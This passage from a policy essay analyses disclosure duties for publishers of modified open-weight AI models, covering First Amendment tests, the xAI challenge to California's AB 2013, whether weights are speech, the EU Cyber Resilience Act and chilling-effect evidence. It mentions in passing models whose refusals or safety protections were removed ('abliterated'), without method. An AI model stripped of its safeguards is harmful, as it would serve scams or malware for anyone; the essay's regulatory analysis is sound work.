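| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, going no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden; most laws pass |

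The easiest test, from *Zauderer*, has become harder to rely on. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that other required disclosures are not "uncontroversial" either. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones but rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

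California's AB 2013 is now the main test of disclosure duties for AI. xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people choose between models on the market. He then applied the *Central Hudson* test and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once the court had more evidence.

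A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups has backed the law on appeal, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the appeals court considered the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later.

Bernal's reasoning is much weaker when applied to a hobbyist. xAI sells access to its models, so information about them helps customers decide what to buy. Someone who gives away a merge under a pseudonym isn't selling anything, so a court could decide that the disclosure isn't commercial speech. The law would then have to pass strict scrutiny. A law covering every publisher therefore faces the greatest legal risk when it applies to hobbyists, whom existing rules miss.

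Careful wording would help. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and not to make businesses adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. Asking producers which model they started from calls for a fact, while asking how dangerous their model is calls for a judgment. Asking whether they removed the model's safety protections is somewhere between, because many producers regard refusals as censorship. Asking whether they changed how often the model refuses gets the same information without taking a side.

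A November 2026 ruling on California's climate laws is consistent with this advice. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the same appeals court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The court temporarily blocked a duty to report indirect emissions and the financial risks of climate change, which take more estimation and judgment to report.

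### Do weights count as speech?

Some people argue that publishing weights is protected speech. The Abundance Institute told the US government in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, said officials may need to tailor their policies to the amendment.

The argument comes from 1990s disputes over encryption, which Rozenshtein (2024) reviews in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program that the State Department treated as a restricted export. A federal appeals court agreed with him that source code can be speech, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled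 before the court could rule again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

Rozenshtein thinks weights differ from source code, which programmers can read. Even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers, and people publish weights so that computers can run them. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against protection, but an article in Lawfare argues for it and would apply strict scrutiny to rules aimed at language models.

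Rozenshtein has the better argument for most uploads. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as someone who publishes a model to protest AI regulation. A researcher might also publish altered weights so that others can analyse them to learn how refusal works, which is closer to Bernstein's reason for publishing code.

Whether model weights count as speech matters more for a ban on publishing models than for a disclosure duty. The answers on a disclosure form are speech even if the weights are not, so the tests for compelled disclosure apply either way. The status of the weights would become important if the law made a hub remove every model without a declaration, though the law might survive even then. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted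 what the program did.

### How the EU's Cyber Resilience Act treats hobbyists

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for software and connected devices, deals with a similar problem by giving different duties to three groups.

Individuals who publish free and open-source software without making money from it have no duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Regular releases don't make a project commercial, and neither do donations if the developer isn't trying to make a profit. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, says a donation link is acceptable even if the money exceeds the project's costs, but not if a donation is in effect the price of access.

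Open-source stewards are organisations, such as some foundations, that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. They must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some serious problems, but the Act exempts them from its fines.

Manufacturers, who charge for software or otherwise make money from it, have the full set of duties. These include a risk assessment, technical documentation and, in most cases, at least five years of support. Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer, at least for the part they changed.

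The same division wouldn't work as well for derivatives. The student would be exempt, which seems right. But a steward has to be a legal person, so an informal team like mradermacher would probably have no duties if it made no money from its files. A company like Venice would be a manufacturer of any software it supplied commercially for download. However, Orrick notes that software running on the supplier's own servers usually falls outside the Act.

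The Act also deals with cybersecurity, so a model that writes scam emails on request isn't insecure in the Act's sense. It is unclear whether weights fit its definition of free software, which depends on openly shared source code.

Two of its ideas are still worth copying. A manufacturer that builds free components into its product has to check them, even though the people who wrote them have no duties. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that put a hobbyist's medical fine-tune into an app would have to test the model's refusals, so the work would fall on the party with money and customers.

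The Act also lets the Commission set up voluntary schemes in which anyone can pay for a security assessment of free software. Under a similar scheme for models, a charity or a commercial user could pay to test a popular fine-tune, and its author could link to the result.

### Is there evidence that such rules discourage people?

A rule has a chilling effect when it discourages people from doing things it doesn't prohibit. Free-software groups criticised the original proposal for the EU's security law, warning of a "chilling effect on open source software development", according to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of the final Act's duties don't apply until December 2027, so the warning hasn't yet been tested.

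Security researchers' experience with copyright law provides some evidence of how legal risk can chill research. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music protection after the recording industry threatened legal action, and presented it four months later. In a survey that the US Commerce Department helped to organise in 2016, 60% of security researchers said fear of legal action might stop them from reporting a flaw to the company responsible. This does not show how much research they abandoned. The threat was also much more serious than having to fill in a disclosure form, because the law prohibited part of the research itself.

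The strongest measurement comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The economist Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many app developers are individuals or very small firms, so the result is a serious warning about compliance costs. But the regulation imposes continuing duties backed by fines of up to 4% of a company's turnover, a far heavier burden than answering four questions once.

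South Korea's experience is more relevant to identity checks. From 2007 it required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. According to the regulator's own figures, the share of comments that were abusive fell by less than one percentage point in the first year. Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than comply. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one Korean internet company. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because users had moved to foreign sites and illegal posts had not clearly fallen.

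None of this evidence measures what model publishers would do, but it suggests that a short declaration poses a modest risk of chilling open research and that universal identity checks pose a real one. The privacy study is also a reason to keep the declaration short, since legislators tend to add questions later.

Some decline in uploads might not harm research, because many models on Hugging Face are near-identical course exercises. The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of lost research. A better measure would be whether people who study refusals, build medical models or work in less common languages published less.

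### Protecting research

A research exemption should protect people from punishment but can still require disclosure. A scientist who publishes an abliterated model for others to study can disclose that in a minute, and anyone using the model needs to know. The scientist needs to be confident that honest disclosure won't lead to a lawsuit or the loss of an account. Models that stay in private repositories need no declaration, because nobody outside the project can download them.

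Deciding who counts as a researcher is harder. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities, a rule that is simple to check but leaves out independent researchers. In 2015, by contrast, the Library of Congress exempted much good-faith security research under American copyright rules, regardless of who did it. A similar exemption here would cover skilled hobbyists, but it would also let a malicious publisher claim to be doing research, so a hub would have to look at what the person did. Someone who documents the method and restricts access to the model has a better claim than someone who advertises working ransomware.

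Researchers have asked for similar protection from AI companies. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and others proposed that developers promise not to sue people or close their accounts for good-faith safety testing. A hub could easily make the same promise.

Many researchers also see documentation as part of openness. Casper and colleagues concentrate on technical safeguards, but they list documentation, identity checks and incident reporting among the other measures proposed for open-weight models. They point out that several parties in different countries often modify a model in turn, making it hard to tell who is accountable for harm. They also argue that the field needs openness about methods and test results as well as weights. A declaration attached to each copy would provide some information about those methods and results.

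Publishers can keep using pseudonyms under such a system. An account that has published under one name for years has a record that users and the hub can check, and it would lose the reputation built on that record if an audit found repeated false answers. A hub could give established accounts lighter checks and test more of the models from new ones, without requiring identity documents from either.
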